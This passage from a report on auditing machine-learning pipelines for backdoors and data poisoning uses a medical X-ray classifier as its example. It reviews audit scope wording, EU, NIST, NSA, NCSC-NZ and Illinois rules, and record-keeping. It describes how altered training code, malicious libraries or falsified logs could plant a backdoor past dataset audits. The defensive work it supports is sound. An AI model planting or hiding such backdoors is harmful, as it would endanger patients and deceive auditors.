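Moving one record out of the account's reach helps much more. If the job log goes straight to a service that the administrator can't edit, it still has its usual 80% chance of revealing the tampering after the attacker has cleaned up the other two. The chance of missing everything falls to

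0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 2.7%

This works only if the entries are true when they arrive. An administrator who can alter the software that writes the log could send false entries to the outside service, so a record the cloud provider makes independently is better evidence.

The NSA and its partners suggest training several different models and comparing their answers, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. This comparison won't help if the supplier trains all the models with the same altered loss code.

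To find weaknesses shared by several pieces of evidence, the auditor can record who could have changed each piece and what software produced it. If the same account or library is listed for several pieces, the auditor should not multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

### Wording the scope of a dataset audit

Many buyers will read only the summary of an audit report, so a careless sentence there can undo the care taken in the rest. This wording for the X-ray audit is unsound:

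> We audited the training data and found no sign of tampering. The model learned only from verified images and is free of backdoors.

The first sentence may be true. The second makes a claim about the training stream and another about the finished model, and the auditor examined neither. A sound version would be:

> We examined the 40,000 stored X-rays and labels whose hashes appear in Annex A and found no sign of poisoning. In trials, our methods detected 75% of the poisoned datasets we prepared, all with poison rates of at least 0.5%. The supplier states that it trained the model on these files, but we did not verify this. We did not examine the downloaded network, the training code, the training machines or the finished model, and we give no assurance about them.

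This wording is longer, but it shows a hospital what to ask about next. It identifies the exact files and gives a detection rate, so "no sign of poisoning" has a definite meaning. It also separates the supplier's statement from the auditor's findings. It lists the unexamined parts by name because a buyer could easily take a general phrase such as "other matters are outside our scope" for legal boilerplate.

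NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) takes the same approach, recommending that organisations document the parts of a model that their secure development practices do not cover. Likewise, a pipeline auditor who re-ran 30 of 1,000 training intervals should report those two numbers and not write that the audit "verified the training run".

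### What the rules cover

A supplier may comply with the law without having had its training code checked, depending on which text it follows, so a hospital that assumes the code was checked may be wrong.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which can include medical software, and covers data in Article 10 and cybersecurity in Article 15. The practices in the NIST document and the NSA guidance are voluntary. In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), issued voluntary advice on AI supply chains, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models.

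| Text | Requirements or advice on data | Does it name training code? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Origin, preparation, errors, gaps and bias | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Protection against data poisoning | No, but it names pre-trained components and covers cybersecurity generally |
| NIST | Provenance, integrity and signs of poisoning | Yes: training libraries, frameworks and pipelines |
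| NSA | Detailed advice on sources, hashes, signatures, storage and filtering | Not directly; one recommendation is to secure training pipelines |
| NCSC-NZ | Quality, poisoning and leaks | Yes: development frameworks and libraries |
| Illinois law | No specific requirement for the audit | No; it names model weights |

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, also covers operations such as labelling and cleaning. An auditor might reasonably include the scripts that perform them, but the article does not cover the loss computation.

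Article 15 is broader. Its text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists attacks on training data and pre-trained components. For the X-ray supplier, that covers the 40,000 images and the downloaded network, but not the code that combines them. But the list isn't exhaustive. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* gives data and model poisoning as examples of cyber-attacks that suppliers must prevent, and one of the Act's recitals mentions a system's digital assets and underlying computer infrastructure. A supplier would therefore struggle to argue that altered training code falls outside the article. The greater danger is that an auditor checks only the listed attacks.

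Controls on code and machines can also count towards compliance. In a report on the draft Act, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2023) concluded that a system may meet the cybersecurity requirement through measures outside the model, although this may not be possible for some newer kinds of AI.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. According to the law firm CMS, the requirements begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date probably applies to the X-ray software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities among the reasons for changing the rules.

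The Act has separate requirements for general-purpose models, and developers can show that they meet these requirements by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. For the models that pose the greatest risks, the code's security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Preventing unauthorised access also makes tampering harder, but a developer could prevent every theft and still train with a malicious library. The code also provides for documentation of the training process, but this would describe the intended process, which may differ from the one that ran.

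#### Guidance from government agencies

NIST is the most explicit about code. It recommends that developers review code, track the provenance of the libraries, frameworks and pipelines they use to build a model, limit access to training pipelines, and monitor activity in them. It rates protecting the training environment as a high priority, but archiving the records of a release, including documentation of the entire training process, as a low one. This ranking is awkward for auditors because a developer can improve its access controls later but often can't recreate a missing record.

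NSA and its partners focus on data, writing that the security of AI systems depends on thorough verification of training data. They want model suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. A supplier could truthfully certify this after training with altered loss code. Under the same advice, developers should store augmented data as a new entry unless the change is temporary. Augmentation during training usually is temporary, so a developer could follow the advice and keep no record of the images the model actually received.

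NCSC-NZ and its partners devote a chapter to software, where they advise checking signatures, scanning for malware and keeping a list of components. Their main concern is software that steals credentials, runs an attacker's commands or has known vulnerabilities. They match attacks on data and models to entries in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. They don't do this for software, although the taxonomy includes control of the source code. They also suggest that users rebuild a model from its components and compare checksums. This can work for packaging and file conversion, but usually not for training.

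#### The Illinois audits

A large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, which are the developer's own published procedures for managing catastrophic risks.

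The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed before the governor signed it, requires a framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. It is unclear whether altered training code counts as unauthorised modification, since the training run that changes the weights is itself authorised.

National standards could also bring training code within the audit. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating them, and the developer must comply with its own framework. If the developer commits in its framework to NIST's practices on training pipelines, the auditor has a reason to check them. Otherwise, the developer might pass without anyone reading its loss function. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the audits apply only to developers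 with annual revenue above $500 million, so the X-ray supplier would not need an audit.

### Preparing for an audit of the pipeline

A supplier who wants an audit to cover more than the X-ray model's dataset has to give the auditor the code repository with its history, the container as it ran, the job and login records, the checkpoints, and a list of accounts that could change any of these. Read-only access is enough for most of this. The auditor should copy the records directly from the systems that hold them, because files selected by the training team may omit something important. WSGR Data Advisor notes that Illinois auditors will have a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents.

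Few people have all the necessary skills. A machine-learning engineer can tell what the loss should be, a security specialist can trace packages and stolen accounts, and a radiologist can recognise a label or mark on an X-ray that makes no medical sense. The Illinois bill requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but that wouldn't guarantee that any of those people can investigate a compromised build service.

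The auditor also needs to be independent of the people who trained the model. NIST recommends a review by a qualified person who was not involved in the design. The Illinois bill goes further by forbidding financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and payments that depend on the result. A five-person company may have nobody suitable and need to hire an outsider. The auditor should report to someone without access to the training machines, so that an insider can't follow the investigation, as the ByteDance intern allegedly did.

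Before training starts, the supplier should record the code's commit hash and the hashes of the downloaded network and every file in the container, and only then draw the random seed. During the run, it should log which images went into each batch and how the code augmented them, and save checkpoints regularly. Each checkpoint should include the weights and the optimiser's internal state, since an auditor needs both to resume training accurately.

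These records need not be large. With Adam, a common optimiser, a checkpoint stores three numbers for each weight: the weight itself and two that Adam keeps. For a model with 86 million weights and four bytes per number, that is about 1 gigabyte, so 50 checkpoints would fit on an inexpensive portable drive. The supplier should keep a copy managed by a different administrator from the one who runs the training machines.

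### What a buyer can ask for

A hospital usually can't inspect its supplier's pipeline, but it can negotiate before signing a contract. NIST suggests that buyers and suppliers agree on who is responsible for each security practice and how each party will attest to it. NCSC-NZ and its partners provide separate questions about data, models, software and hardware, and recommend considering audit rights in contracts. If a supplier answers the software questions by describing its data checks, the hospital still lacks evidence about the software.

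The certificate that NSA and its partners recommend would be more useful if it also covered the pipeline. The hospital could ask for a clause such as this:

> For each release, the supplier will list the hashes of the training data, starting network, code and packages. It will notify the hospital within three days of learning that an attacker may have altered any of them.

The second sentence matters because news of a malicious package often arrives after training has finished.

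The hospital can also ask for an independent auditor's summary, including the scope line, and check that the summary's hash matches the delivered model's. It should test every update on its own X-rays, although ordinary X-rays are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. Finally, it can limit the harm a backdoor could do by having a doctor promptly read every X-ray, so that a false "normal" result can delay a diagnosis but not prevent it.

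### Objections to auditing the pipeline

Most developers can't afford every check in the assurance case, and NIST does not expect them to. It describes its practices as a starting point rather than a checklist, and lists cost and feasibility among the factors to consider. In the X-ray example, the four additional checks take 40 days. At an assumed €1,000 a day, the supplier would spend €40,000 to lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. On those figures, the checks pay for themselves only if a backdoor would cause more than about €2.5 million in harm:

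€40,000 / 0.0158 ≈ €2.5 million

A collapsed lung can kill if it is missed, so a product used to detect it in dozens of hospitals could easily pass that threshold. An app that sorts holiday photographs probably would not, but its developer can still keep the basic records and search its installation logs for known malicious packages, which may take a day or two. Developers who use the same training library could also share the cost of reviewing it. A company that cannot afford any of this can still limit its claims to what its dataset audit supports.

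Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the auditor may need to see code that a competitor would pay for. Each account given to an outsider is also another account that an attacker could steal. The Illinois bill lets developers require auditors to work on site, restrict note-taking and copying, and redact the published report. These protections are reasonable, but they can weaken an audit. If the auditor has to do all the work on the supplier's computers, malicious software on them could change the results. As a compromise, the auditor could bring a clean machine and leave its storage drives with the supplier afterwards. Redactions should not cover the scope line, since a supplier can disclose that someone reviewed its loss function without disclosing the function.

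Other critics argue that testing the finished model is enough, because patients are affected by what the software does, not by how the supplier trained it. This is a good argument, because a model test can catch a backdoor from a route that nobody thought to include in the assurance case. In the example, a scan that found only a fifth of backdoors still reduced the risk more than ten times as much as a second dataset audit. A small supplier with time for only one more check could sensibly choose the scan.

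Repeating a scan adds little if it always misses the same kinds of backdoor, and some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient test. How much this matters depends on how the hospital uses the model. If doctors read every X-ray within the hour and the software only suggests which to read first, outcome testing may well be enough. If the hospital lets the software dismiss X-rays that no doctor will read, a mark in the corner of one image could make it dismiss a patient with a collapsed lung, and staff could not detect the problem from the model's accuracy on all the other X-rays.
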